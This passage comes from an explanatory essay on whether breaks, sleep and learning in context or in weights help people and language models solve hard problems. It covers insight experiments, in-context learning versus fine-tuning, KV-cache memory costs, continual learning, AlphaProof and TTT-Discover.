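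Deeper sleep went with the lowest rate of insight in the French experiment and the highest in the German one. The different tasks may explain this, but the groups were also small, and neither team could assign people to a stage of sleep. Löwe and colleagues found more insight after the break overall, 71% against 49.5% in an earlier study of theirs without one. Their room was dark and soundproof, so chance cues from outside cannot explain the gain, but other differences between the two studies might.

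In the French experiment, insight came on average 94 strings after the break. The nap made people more likely to notice something once they were working again, whereas Poincaré's answer seemed to come to him during his journey.

The results are less favorable to sleep when a problem requires a new way of looking at it rather than the discovery of a hidden regularity. In *Sleep Does Not Promote Solving Classical Insight Problems and Magic Tricks*, Schönauer, Brodt and colleagues (2018) tested 77 people on three old puzzles and ten filmed magic tricks. One puzzle was to correct the matchstick equation VIII = VI − II by moving a single match. Moving one from the equals sign to the minus sign gives VIII − VI = II. Half the participants spent three hours asleep or awake between their two attempts, and the others made both attempts without a break. On the second attempt at the magic tricks, each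 group solved between 19% and 22% of those it had missed. Neither sleep nor the break helped with the puzzles.

A null result from 77 people is weak evidence against a small effect. Schönauer and colleagues calculate that their experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a factor that explained 10% of the variation in scores, but Sio and Ormerod's average effect of 0.29 corresponds to only about 2%. Participants also had just a minute on each puzzle before the break, which may have been too little to get properly stuck. The experiment therefore rules out a large benefit on these puzzles, but not a typical one. In another experiment from the same laboratory, Brodt, Pöhlchen and colleagues (2018) tested riddles, anagrams and a visual search for changes, and reported the result in their title, *Incubation, not sleep, aids problem-solving*.

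Schönauer and colleagues add that a later experiment found the hidden-rule benefit in young adults but not in older ones, and that Wagner's own group did not obtain such high rates again. Some of the better evidence that the brain can make progress on a particular problem overnight comes from a 2019 study by Kristin Sanders and colleagues, who paired unsolved puzzles with sounds and replayed half of the sounds while people slept. The next morning, people solved nearly a third of the puzzles whose sounds had been replayed and about a fifth of the others. Each person served as their own comparison, so differences in how well people slept cannot explain the result.

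### Ideas outside the laboratory

Solving matchstick puzzles as a student is very different from doing research. *When the Muses Strike* (Gable, Hopper and Schooler, 2019) came closer to research by asking professional physicists and writers, 98 people in one study and 87 in another, to report their most creative idea each day. About one fifth of these ideas came during mind wandering, strictly defined as doing something other than work while thinking about something other than the problem.

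Participants rated such ideas as no more creative or important than the rest, but were more likely to describe them as "aha" moments and to say the ideas had got them past an obstacle. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Meandering Path to That ‘Aha!’ Moment* reports that in follow-up surveys people rated their ideas as slightly more creative than they had at first, but less important.

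The study suggests that Poincaré's experience is fairly common among working scientists, though most of their good ideas arrive in other ways. The one-fifth figure doesn't show that mind wandering is productive, because chores, travel and idle thought may take up more than a fifth of the day. If they do, ideas came at a lower rate during them than at other times. The study also relies on people's own accounts of where their ideas came from.

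### What each explanation means for a language model

If breaks help by clearing fixation on a failed attempt, a language model does not need them, because it can start a new session without that attempt in its context. This removes the attempt more thoroughly than human forgetting does, and it takes no time.

If breaks help because some process continues in the background, an idle model gets no benefit from them. If a user saves a context and reloads it after a month, the model will compute the same probabilities for the next token as it would have after a second, because the text and weights haven't changed and no activation has spread in the meantime. But a program can supply some of the missing computation by keeping the model running, as Branwen proposed. Chance cues are even easier to supply, since a program can add unrelated material to the context whenever the model is stuck.

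Sleep may be harder to replace. In the hidden-rule experiments, people complete dozens or hundreds of similar trials, and the brain seems to extract a pattern from them. Löwe and colleagues speculate that the brain generally weakens its connections during sleep, much as engineers shrink a network's weights during training to stop it from memorising irrelevant detail. If that is how sleep helps, the nearest equivalent for a language model would be further training on the day's work, which deployed models don't get. But there is still little evidence for this mechanism in humans, and a model can look for a pattern in hundreds of trials by rereading them in its context.

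### Wrong turns in long conversations

Language models get stuck on their own early mistakes. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming and arithmetic word problems. A simulated user revealed the instructions piece by piece instead of in a single message, and performance fell by an average of 39%. The models' best performance dropped a little, but they became much less reliable, so the same model might do well on a task in one conversation and badly in the next. Models often guessed at missing details, gave a full answer too early, and then kept to it as new information came in, without recovering from their mistakes.

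In one version of the experiment, which was close to a restart, the researchers put all the pieces into one message at the start of a new conversation. The models did nearly as well as with the original instructions, so the fragmented wording was not the main problem. In another version, the simulated user repeated all the pieces at the end of the long conversation, with the model's earlier answers still in the context. This recovered only part of the loss. The model now had all the information it needed, and the main difference from a fresh start was the record of its own earlier attempts. The result looks much like fixation. The researchers advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to start a new one with everything they have specified so far.

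In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that the drop occurs because models misjudge what the user wants, not because they lack ability. They report that a method for correcting this misjudgment reduces the drop considerably across several models. If they are right, the experiment is less relevant to research, where a mathematician can usually state the whole problem at the start. But misunderstanding the user does not fully explain why repeating every requirement at the end helps less than starting again.

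Some developers have automated the restart. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), a paper on how a model's earlier turns affect its later ones, cites ERGO, a method that detects jumps in the model's uncertainty about its next token. After a jump, the program condenses the user's requests into a single message and resets the context. ERGO's developers reported an average gain of more than 50% over letting the conversation continue. The tasks were short and had known answers, so the gain may not carry over to an open problem in mathematics.

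Whether restarting helps depends on where the mistake comes from. Suppose a model starts down a wrong path in 60% of sessions and never recovers. Continuing a failed session is useless, but three new ones give a chance of 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%, that at least one starts well. This holds only if the wrong turns happen by chance. In the nine-dot puzzle, one of those Schönauer and colleagues used, the solver must connect a square of nine dots with four straight lines without lifting the pen. Most people start by assuming that the lines have to stay inside the square. A model may have equally strong habits in its weights from reading thousands of solutions of one type, and every new session would then begin with the same mistake. To prevent this, a person or a program would have to put something different into the context.

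Restarting a model also discards anything useful from the failed attempt. People who return from a break are usually less attached to a wrong idea but still remember what they learned about the problem. A model keeps its earlier findings only if someone saves them, and a summary of those findings may also include the false assumption.

Most of the breaks in these experiments lasted between a few minutes and a night, and people could solve the problems in minutes with knowledge they already had. The experiments are therefore good evidence about getting unstuck, but they are weak evidence about how someone's understanding changes over years. When Wiles went back to the approach he had dropped three years earlier, he may well have seen it more freshly, but he also had the special primes from his failed attempt. A language model that starts again with an empty context could get the fresh look,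 but it would not have the primes.

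## Whether a new concept can be held in context or must be learned into the weights

A program could give a restarted model Wiles's special primes by copying a description of them into its context. According to premise 2, this would not be enough, because reading about an idea is different from having made it part of how one thinks. A researcher who has used a concept for a while seems to do something similar to a compiler, which translates instructions a person can read into code a machine runs directly.

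For example, a student who has just read that a function f is odd if f(−x) = −f(x) can check, with some effort, that x³ is odd. A mathematician who sees the integral of x³ cos x from −1 to 1 writes down 0 almost at once, because the part from −1 to 0 cancels the part from 0 to 1. She noticed without being told that oddness mattered, and she combined it with the fact that an odd function times an even one is odd. A thinker has compiled a concept if they can use it quickly, without a prompt, and together with other ideas, and don't need to look up its definition.

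For a language model, not looking up the definition would mean working without it in the context. But a model with the definition in its context might still use the concept quickly, unprompted and in combination with other concepts. Its attention layers, the parts of the network that gather information from earlier tokens, draw on the whole context at every step, so the model doesn't have to interrupt its work to look something up, as a student would. Premise 2 therefore depends on whether a model uses a concept less well after only reading about it in context than after training on it.

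### The case for changing the weights

Patel returned to the subject in June 2026 with *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. He considers the suggestion that a model could keep its first six months in a job in its context. He thinks this is impractical because the stored material would keep growing as the model learned from more users. He also argues that people compress what they learn and that compression helps them generalise. He compares the detail in which a model holds its context to the memory of the few people who can recall tables of random numbers years later.

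There is good reason to expect compression to help, because it can force a learner to find a general rule. A list of the squares of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 doesn't include the square of 1,001. A learner without room for the list would have to find the rule, "multiply the number by itself", which works for every number. Training puts some of this pressure on a network, because the weights can't store all the training text word for word. A context doesn't, because it keeps every token. But compression helps only if the learner finds the right rule and keeps the details that will matter later.

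Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks most discussion of continual learning is about losing track of information, when the harder problem is building new knowledge. He says no system of notes could give a 15-year-old what 20 years of work in a field would. He supports this with a thought experiment about a program that learns to play the Atari game Breakout. The program starts with random weights, and its learning rule adjusts them over a million steps so that it plays better. Suppose a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, trains on a record of this process until it can predict the program's moves. Its developers then freeze its weights and ask it to carry on.

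To keep improving as the program would, the transformer would have to reproduce the effect of further weight changes while its own weights stayed fixed. An ideal learner that could consider every possible program would discover the original learning rule and run it, but a real transformer is limited to whichever of its own possible settings comes closest. Byrnes expects the same limit when a language model imitates people. He thinks it can imitate a man called Joe as he is today, or as he would be after a month of studying a branch of mathematics, but not the process by which Joe would spend years building a new field.

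Byrnes's point is narrow, and he does not conclude that language models are bound to fail. He argues convincingly that a frozen network will not automatically acquire a human's way of learning, but he doesn't establish how much it can learn in some other way. In a 2022 paper on "algorithm distillation", Michael Laskin and colleagues trained a transformer on records of other programs learning, and reported that it then improved at new tasks with its weights fixed. Byrnes mentions the paper but hesitates to take it at face value. He also says that letting the model write out thousands of steps of reasoning changes nothing. That seems too strong, because each written step becomes input to the next, so a long run can carry out calculations that a single pass through the network cannot. In principle, a model could work through a learning algorithm in its written steps, though far too slowly to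 be practical.

The brain appears to learn in two ways, one fast and one slow. In 1995 James McClelland and colleagues proposed the theory of complementary learning systems, in which the hippocampus quickly records individual experiences and the neocortex slowly learns what many experiences have in common. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) explains that a brain would need both because the hippocampus can take in something new without disturbing the general knowledge in the neocortex, and the brain can then replay the new memory until the neocortex has absorbed it. A deployed model's context and weights roughly correspond to these two systems, and the theory suggests that the lack of a pathway between them is a real limitation. It also implies that a brain with only slow learning would be at a disadvantage, so it doesn't support putting everything into the weights.

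### The case for keeping the concept in context

In his February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei described in-context learning as similar to human learning on the job, "but a little weaker and a little short term." He thought that this, together with broad training, "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre, though he was not sure.

Patel replied that context lengths had grown from about 2,000 to 128,000 tokens between 2020 and 2023 and had stayed in roughly the same range since. He added that people find models worse at taking everything into account when the context is much longer than that. Amodei called this an engineering problem that can happen when developers train a model on short contexts and then offer users longer ones. In his June essay, Patel took Amodei's remark as a bad sign. He asked why training on many office tasks should prepare a model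 to build a business from scratch if skill at short tasks does not carry over to long ones.

Some theoretical work suggests that context and weights are less different than they look. A transformer consists of a stack of blocks. In each block, attention collects information from the context into a list of numbers, and a small network called an MLP then processes the list, beginning by multiplying it by a matrix of weights W. Let a(x) be the list for the current token x without some piece of context C, and a(C, x) the list with it. With the context present, the MLP starts by computing W·a(C, x). *Learning without training* (2025) shows that one can get the same result without the context by adding a correction to the weights. In the simplest case it is

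ΔW = W (a(C, x) − a(x)) a(x)ᵀ / ‖a(x)‖²

When the MLP multiplies a(x) by W + ΔW, the ΔW term equals W (a(C, x) − a(x)), which is exactly what the context contributed. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) proves a similar result for a block like those in Google's Gemma models. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result and checks it on a small transformer that fits straight lines to data, but leaves models trained on language to future work.

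The correction depends on the token. Suppose that W leaves every list unchanged, that a(x) is (1, 0), and that the context turns it into (1, 2). The formula gives a ΔW that does the same, but this ΔW has no effect on a token whose list is (0, 1). If the context matters for that token too, it needs a different correction. Training, by contrast, makes one change that must work for every later token. The computer never makes the implicit corrections, and nothing remains of them when the context is gone. So the theory weakens the claim that only new weights can change how a network treats something, but it does not show that a model will use a new concept well.

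### What fine-tuning misses

The most direct test is to give a model the same new facts in its context and, separately, through fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on a small set of new texts. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) did this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*.

One of their datasets came from the paper in which Lukas Berglund and colleagues described the reversal curse. It contains 3,600 training examples about invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". The name always comes before the description for one group of celebrities, while another group appears in both orders, in separate examples. The researchers gave the model a description of someone in the first group and checked whether it rated the right name as more likely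 than three wrong ones.

With the whole training set in its context, the model was right nearly every time. After fine-tuning, it almost never was, although guessing would have scored about 25%. It did worse than guessing because it preferred names it had learned to produce in training. The examples about Barrington had made the description more likely to follow her name, but not the reverse. When the sentence is in context, the model can use it in either direction.

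Context still beat fine-tuning on the other datasets, but by less. One had 100 comparisons between nonsense creatures, each repeated in ten examples. The model might learn that "femp are more dangerous than glon" and then have to say whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that the nonsense words interfered, because when they replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, the model did much worse at answering from context. This could matter for discoveries, since new fields tend to have unfamiliar terms.

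A larger dataset had 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects. It copied real relationships, such as dogs being mammals and mammals being warm-blooded, but replaced the words with invented ones. Putting the articles in context worked better overall than training on them, especially for reversals and for conclusions that combined two facts. It hardly helped when the articles gave only the larger category that a category belonged to, and the model had to infer the rest. For the largest datasets, the researchers put only an eighth of the documents in context, partly because the model did worse as the context grew longer.

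They also tested a made-up procedure, a version of differentiation with rules such as changing bˣ to xᵇ and sin to "meep". With only a few examples, learning from context worked better than fine-tuning. More examples steadily improved fine-tuning but made little difference in context. A smaller version of Gemini also did worse from context than from fine-tuning on some tests about categories. These exceptions favour premise 2, because years of research involve far more than a few examples.

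Combining the methods often gave the best results. The researchers had a model read the training texts in context and write down what followed from them, including reversals, and then added these inferences to the fine-tuning data. In many cases this beat context alone. The weights could hold the knowledge in a flexible form, but only after a model had worked out its consequences in context.

All these results come from one old family of models. The comparison also didn't include long written reasoning, which might have helped the model work out a reversal after fine-tuning. But the experiment shows that training a model on a fact doesn't guarantee that the model can use it.

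In later work on latent learning, the same laboratory tried to identify more exactly what is missing. The term comes from experiments in the 1920s in which rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ran past food and water in a maze. When they became hungry or thirsty, they went straight to the right place, so they had learned the locations before they had any use for them. Lampinen and colleagues argue that neural networks are bad at this kind of learning.

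One study trained small transformers from scratch on codebooks that each paired 40 input symbols with outputs drawn from a set of 128. Some training documents listed a codebook's pairs, and others used the codebook to encode a message. For some codebooks, certain pairs appeared in the lists but never in the messages. After training, the network could recite those pairs, and it could encode with them when the list was in its context. Without the list, it scored close to zero at encoding with them, even though the pairs were stored in its weights.

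The researchers then added a memory that supplied a relevant training document along with irrelevant ones, and the network did very well on the withheld pairs. They call the memory an oracle because they ensured that it always included a useful document, whereas a working system would have to find one for itself. When they left out training documents in which the network could practise using information from earlier in the same text, the score with the memory fell to about 6%, and to about 12% in a similar experiment on reversals. So the ability to use a record must also be learned into the weights.

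In a simulated maze modelled on the rat experiments, the memory helped the network reach objects that had never been its target, though its performance was still far from perfect. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that turning a memory into a long series of actions is harder than looking up a single fact. Research is probably more like navigating the maze than looking up a fact.

### Learning an invented language or rule system

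A new theory is more than a list of facts, so tests in which a model has to learn a whole system are relevant here. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) used artificial languages that have grammar but no meaning. In one language, a symbol turns into either 9 8 7 or 8 7 with equal probability, and higher rules arrange such pieces into longer strings. The researchers gave 18 open models up to 1,024 strings from a language, either in context or by fine-tuning, and then tested whether each model rated new correct strings as more likely than incorrect ones, including some with only small errors.

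Fine-tuning generally did better than learning from context on new strings from the language the model had studied. On other languages, the two methods did equally well, and both worked only when the language differed slightly from the one studied. Learning from context also varied more from model to model and depended on which symbols the language used. Larger models were better at learning from context, but size made no difference to fine-tuning. The largest model in the experiment had 13 billion weights, so fine-tuning's advantage may be smaller for the best models today.

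This is consistent with the celebrity experiment because the tasks are different. Learning the regularities of a language requires many examples of the same thing, and small changes to the weights are good at accumulating those. Reversing a stated fact requires using a single sentence in a way the model hasn't been trained to use it. Wiles probably relied on both kinds of learning. His intuition about what a proof would depend on came from years of examples, but he also remembered the special primes specifically and put them to a new use.

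*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can learn realistic new material from context. Experts wrote 500 contexts on subjects such as the legal system of an invented country, a new programming language, or experimental data that follow an unfamiliar law. The contexts averaged about 10,000 tokens, and the longest had 65,000. The one model tested without the contexts solved less than 1% of the tasks, so its existing knowledge was little help.

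Given the contexts, ten leading models solved an average of 17.2% of the tasks, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. The average fell to 11.8% on the hardest category, where a model had to find a law in data or reason about a simulated environment. Many failures occurred because the model ignored something in the context. Each task had an average of 16.6 marking criteria, so some of the failed answers may have been mostly right. Much stronger models have come out since, so the scores are probably out of date. In July 2026, though, *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) reported that twelve methods for helping models with these tasks gave only limited gains over supplying the full context.

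CL-bench weakens Amodei's case. If models make so many mistakes with 10,000 tokens of new material, giving them ten million would not solve the problem by itself. However, CL-bench did not test whether training on the material would have worked better.

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, looked inside the network for an explanation. They put an unrelated word on each square of a grid of 16 or 25 squares, then showed a model only the words visited on a long random walk between neighbouring squares. After enough steps, the model's patterns of activity for the words were arranged like the grid, so the model had in some sense formed a map.

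The models often couldn't use the maps, which Lepori and colleagues call largely "inert". They could continue a walk immediately, but they struggled when the walk was in the user's message and they had to give the next word in their reply, only a few tokens later. In another test, the researchers gave examples of a rule, such as moving two squares down, and asked the models to apply it to a new word. The best results were around 40%, on the smaller grid. When the researchers listed the coordinates of every word instead, some models scored above 75% on that grid, so the rule was not the main difficulty.

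The four models examined this way were fairly small. Leading commercial models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, had some success at applying rules to the grid but were unreliable. Writing out the map probably helps because it turns a pattern of activity into text, which the model can use more easily. A person who has compiled a concept doesn't need this step, but using a concept slowly can still lead to a discovery.

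These experiments contradict premise 2 as a general claim. A record in the context can be more useful than a change in the weights, and after ordinary fine-tuning a model may be able to recite something it can't apply. A narrower version of the premise is still plausible. When understanding means having a feel for patterns across thousands of cases, current models seem to need training to acquire it reliably.

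### How much memory a long context takes

Patel's objection that a growing context does not scale is partly a matter of arithmetic. To avoid processing the whole context again for every new token, the computer stores two lists of numbers per token, called keys and values, in each layer of the network. Together they make up the key-value cache. In the standard design, each layer divides its keys and values among several heads, which are units that look for different things in the context. The space that one token needs is

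bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The head dimension is the length of each head's list. In the configuration that Alibaba published in 2025 for its open model Qwen3-235B-A22B, there are 94 layers, 4 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128. At two bytes per number, this gives

2 × 94 × 4 × 128 × 2 = 192,512 bytes

A million tokens would therefore take about 193 gigabytes. The model's 235 billion weights take about 470 gigabytes at the same precision, so the cache would be about two fifths of their size. The ratio depends heavily on the model's design. For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, from 2024, a million tokens would need about 328 gigabytes, more than twice as much as the weights. DeepSeek-V3 stores its keys and values in compressed form and would need only about 70 gigabytes.

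One copy of the weights can serve many users, but every session with different contents needs its own cache. A researcher who reads and thinks at 150 words a minute for six hours a day, 250 days a year, would go through 13.5 million words a year, or about 18 million tokens. Wiles spent roughly eight years on Fermat's Last Theorem. In the Qwen model, the cache for eight years at this rate would take up nearly 28 terabytes, about 60 times the space of the weights. With ordinary attention, the computer would then also have to compare each new token with all 144 million earlier ones.

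Patel is right, then, that a model of this type can't practically keep years of thought in its context. But the text itself takes up far less space than the cache. The 144 million tokens would be well under a gigabyte as plain text, and a program could store all of them and load only what the model needed. A single new concept would easily fit in context, since a definition with proofs and worked examples might run to 50,000 tokens, which would take about 10 gigabytes of cache.

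### A model frozen before a scientific revolution

Byrnes proposes a harder test than learning a single concept. He imagines filling a model's context, without changing its weights, with a huge textbook on a new field of science very unlike anything in the training data. He asks whether the model could understand, criticise and build on the field, and answers "absolutely not." If he is right, a group of frozen models sealed in a data centre for a century could not produce the new sciences that a group of brilliant people would.

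Darwin's notebooks could be used to test this. A developer would train a model only on text from before July 1837, freeze its weights, and give it the notebooks up to the end of 1838. The model could probably explain what Darwin meant by a hundred thousand wedges, since the passage would be in its context. A better test of whether it had grasped natural selection would be to ask, without mentioning the notebooks, why many of the beetles on a windy island can't fly, and see whether it suggested that flying beetles were blown out to sea before they could breed. A still harder test would be to ask for a consequence of the theory that Darwin had not written down.

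The experiment would need a second copy of the model, fine-tuned on the notebooks, and perhaps a third, fine-tuned on the notebooks and on inferences the model had drawn from them. If Premise 2 is right, the fine-tuned copies should do better on the beetles. The work on latent learning gives some reason to doubt this for the second copy, which might recite the notebooks without understanding the concept, but the third has a better chance.

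This test wouldn't work on ordinary models, because they were trained on *On the Origin of Species* and a great deal of writing about it. A model trained only on text from before 1837 would probably reason less well than today's models, because much less text survives from that period than they train on. If it missed the point about the beetles, the cause could be that its weights were frozen or that it wasn't capable enough to understand Darwin. To tell these apart, the researchers would also have to test how well it learned from notes on subjects that were already familiar in 1837.

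## Models that update their weights while working on a problem

Premise 3, that deployed models undergo no lasting change, is true of commercial chatbots. But researchers have built systems whose weights change during use, and one of them has set records on open problems. The main difficulty in building such systems is catastrophic forgetting.

### Why new training damages old abilities

Training a network on a new task can make it worse at an earlier one, even if the network has only two weights. Suppose it takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with both weights starting at 0. The first task is to output 2 when the input is (1, 1). Training raises both weights equally until they reach (1, 1), which gives the right output. The second task is to output 3 when the input is (1, 0). Only w₁ affects this output, so training changes only w₁, and the weights end at (3, 1). The network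 now gets the second task right, but on the first it outputs 4 instead of 2.

The weights (3, −1) would have solved both tasks, but training did not find them because it was reducing the error on the second task alone. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* explains that the same happens in large networks, where nothing in the new training preserves performance on the old task.

One remedy, replay, mixes old examples in with the new ones. In the small network, alternating between the two tasks moves the weights towards (3, −1). The system has to store something about everything it has ever learned, a drawback Christopher Kanan explains in Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Challenging AI to Learn Better*. In a variant called generative replay, the network produces imitations of its old examples.

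Developers can also penalise changes to the weights that mattered for earlier tasks. In this example, both weights mattered equally for the first task. If the penalty is the squared change in each weight, and the error on the second task is also squared, w₁ stops at 2. The network then outputs 3 on the first task and 2 on the second, so it is wrong by 1 on both. With a stronger penalty, it would do better on the first task but worse on the second. Researchers call this trade-off the stability–plasticity dilemma.

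The remaining standard remedy is to freeze the old weights and add new ones. A third weight of 2, active only during the second task, would solve both tasks, provided something switches it on at the right time. The most popular version for language models is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. In a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, LoRA freezes all 16.8 million numbers and trains two thin tables, whose product is added to the original. At a typical setting (rank 32), the thin tables hold 262,144 numbers, or about 1.6% as many. Transformer compares this to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, which works for small changes but will not turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

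A network can also lose the ability to learn new things. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues trained networks on thousands of tasks in a row, each requiring the network to tell two kinds of photograph apart. Accuracy fell from about 89% on early tasks to about 77% by the 2,000th, roughly what a simple linear model achieves. Forgetting can't explain the drop, because each test covered the task the network had just practised. The researchers prevented most of the drop by regularly resetting a few little-used units to random values, a method they call continual backpropagation. Sutton, one of Dohare's co-authors, told Sequoia Capital that the ideas behind this method make forgetting "totally curable" too. The 2024 experiments don't establish that, because they didn't measure how well networks retained old tasks.

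### Storing new text in the weights

Lampinen and colleagues found that fine-tuning works better when a model first writes down what follows from the new texts. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained a model to do this well. In the inner loop of their method, SEAL, the model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications, called a self-edit. A program fine-tunes the model on the list, then tests it on questions about the passage without showing it the passage again. In the outer loop, the program tries several self-edits for each passage and trains the model to write more like the one that led to the best answers.

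The model, which had seven billion weights, answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before this fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the passage alone raised the score to 33.5%. Adding the model's own implications raised it to 39.7%, and using implications written by GPT-4.1, a stronger model from OpenAI, instead raised it to 46.3%. After two rounds of the outer loop, the small model's own implications raised the score to 47.0%, slightly higher than with GPT-4.1's.

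The model's scores on earlier passages gradually fell as it took in new ones. Testing a single self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds. The method also needs questions with known answers, which nobody has for a theory that is still being developed. Zweiger and colleagues chose passages that the model could already understand in context, so they found a better way to store what a model can understand, not a way to help it understand more.

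Researchers at Google tried changing the network's design. *Nested Learning* (2025) treats a network as a set of parts that each compress what they have seen into their weights, at different speeds. Hope, a model built on this principle, has a series of memory blocks. A fast block might update every few dozen tokens and a slow one every few thousand, so new information can change the fast block quickly while older knowledge stays in the slow one. On this view, forgetting is a natural result of compression, because a network with limited capacity must lose some information to make room for more.

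Hope did better than standard transformers on several tests, but the versions tested had at most 1.3 billion weights. The tests also didn't measure whether Hope could pick up new skills in realistic settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the method probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less." When an investor asked Ali Behrouz, the lead author, whether his results were enough to achieve continual learning, he said he doubted it.

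### Practising on variants of one problem

Learning to solve one hard problem is a more modest goal, because it doesn't matter much if the model forgets other things. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof does this for competition mathematics. It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A network with three billion weights generates possible next steps, and a search program explores the most promising ones. In its main training, AlphaProof practised on about 80 million formal statements.

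*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes test-time reinforcement learning, a method AlphaProof can use when a long search fails. First, Google's Gemini model writes variants of the target problem, such as special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps. If the target is about all whole numbers, for example, a variant might cover only even ones. The program gives promising variants back to Gemini to build on, and ends up with hundreds of thousands.

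The program then makes a specialist copy of the network, which tries to prove or disprove the variants and the target. The copy trains on the steps of every proof or disproof that Lean accepts, and the program discards failed attempts. This stage imitates the main training, in which a tenth of the examples came from human-written proofs, a form of replay. As the copy improves, it can solve harder variants, and eventually it may solve the target.

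At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems it attempted, after two to three days of this training on each. One of them was the competition's hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. It failed on both combinatorics problems. Hubert and colleagues also tested it on 258 past Olympiad problems and 189 from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. They measured computing in time on TPUs, Google's AI chips.

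| Average computing per problem | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Test-time training, 50 TPU days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Test-time training, 500 TPU days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

These figures may overstate the value of training, because the largest training runs used 1,000 times as much computing as the largest search. Increasing search from two minutes to twelve hours, a factor of 360, added 10.5 percentage points on the Olympiad problems and 11.5 on the Putnam problems. If each tenfold increase had continued to add the same amount, 500 TPU days of search would have solved about 56% and 53%, only slightly less than training did. Search may well have levelled off before then, but the published results include no search that large.

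The benchmark runs also trained on variants of many targets at once, so some of the improvement on one problem may have come from training meant for another.

### Training a model to set one record

AlphaProof's test problems had known solutions. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) tried to beat the best known results on open problems. They applied their method, TTT-Discover, to gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI.

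One of the problems was Paul Erdős's minimum overlap problem, from 1955. The aim is to split the whole numbers from 1 to 2n into two sets of equal size, A and B, so that when every number in B is subtracted from every number in A, the most common difference occurs as few times as possible. For the numbers 1 to 4, the sets {1, 4} and {2, 3} give the differences −1, −2, 2 and 1 once each. The sets {1, 2} and {3, 4} are worse because they give −2 twice.

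For large n, the smallest achievable maximum is about c times n, where c is a constant whose exact value is unknown. A suitable step function, whose graph is made of flat pieces, gives an upper bound on c. The best human result, by Jan Kristian Haugland, used 51 pieces to show that c is at most 0.380927.

TTT-Discover starts with an archive of random step functions and runs for 50 rounds. In each round, the program picks eight functions from the archive, and the model makes 64 attempts to improve on each. An attempt consists of written reasoning followed by Python code, which runs for up to ten minutes. The program checks the resulting function and assigns a reward, which is higher when the bound on c is smaller and zero if the function breaks the rules. It adds the new functions to the archive and then updates the model's weights once, using all 512 attempts.

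To choose where to start, the program scores each archived function s as

Q(s) + u · P(s) · √(1 + T) / (1 + n(s))

Q(s) is the best reward so far from attempts that started at s, and P(s) is larger for functions that rank higher in the archive. T is the number of expansions so far, n(s) is the number from s and its descendants, and u is a constant. The second term favours functions that the program has rarely tried, so it doesn't start every attempt from the current best one.

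Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward, but here only the best attempt matters. The program therefore gives each attempt i, with reward Rᵢ, the factor

fᵢ = e^(βRᵢ) / (average of e^(βR)) − 1

where the average covers the attempts from the same starting point. It then changes each weight w in the network by

new w = old w + η · average of fᵢ · ∂(log pᵢ)/∂w

where η is the step size and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to attempt i. A positive factor makes similar attempts more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. There is also a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

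Suppose three attempts earn rewards of 1, 2 and 3. A method that compared each reward with the average would give them factors of −1, 0 and 1. With β = 2, the formula gives about −0.95, −0.65 and 1.60, so the model also learns to avoid the middle attempt. Training becomes unstable if β is too high early on. Later, when improvements are tiny, too low a β leaves all the factors close to zero, and the model hardly learns. The program therefore adjusts β for each starting point.

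The training changes only a LoRA add-on of rank 32. A full run costs about $500, or two cents per attempt.

### What the training added

Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared TTT-Discover with two methods that used the same model and the same number of attempts (25,600) but kept the weights fixed. One was repeated sampling, in which every attempt starts from scratch. The other was OpenEvolve, an open-source version of Google's evolutionary search program AlphaEvolve, which puts earlier solutions into the model's prompts. The researchers did not report OpenEvolve scores for every problem.

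| Problem | Best human | Repeated sampling | OpenEvolve | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380906 | 0.380965 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.50973 | 1.51004 | 1.50719 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.9015 | 0.9344 | 0.9449 | 0.9591 |
| Speed of a chip program, microseconds (lower) | 1,371 | 5,390 | – | 1,161 |
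| Programming contest score (higher) | 566,997 | 554,171 | – | 567,062 |
| Removing noise from cell data (higher) | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

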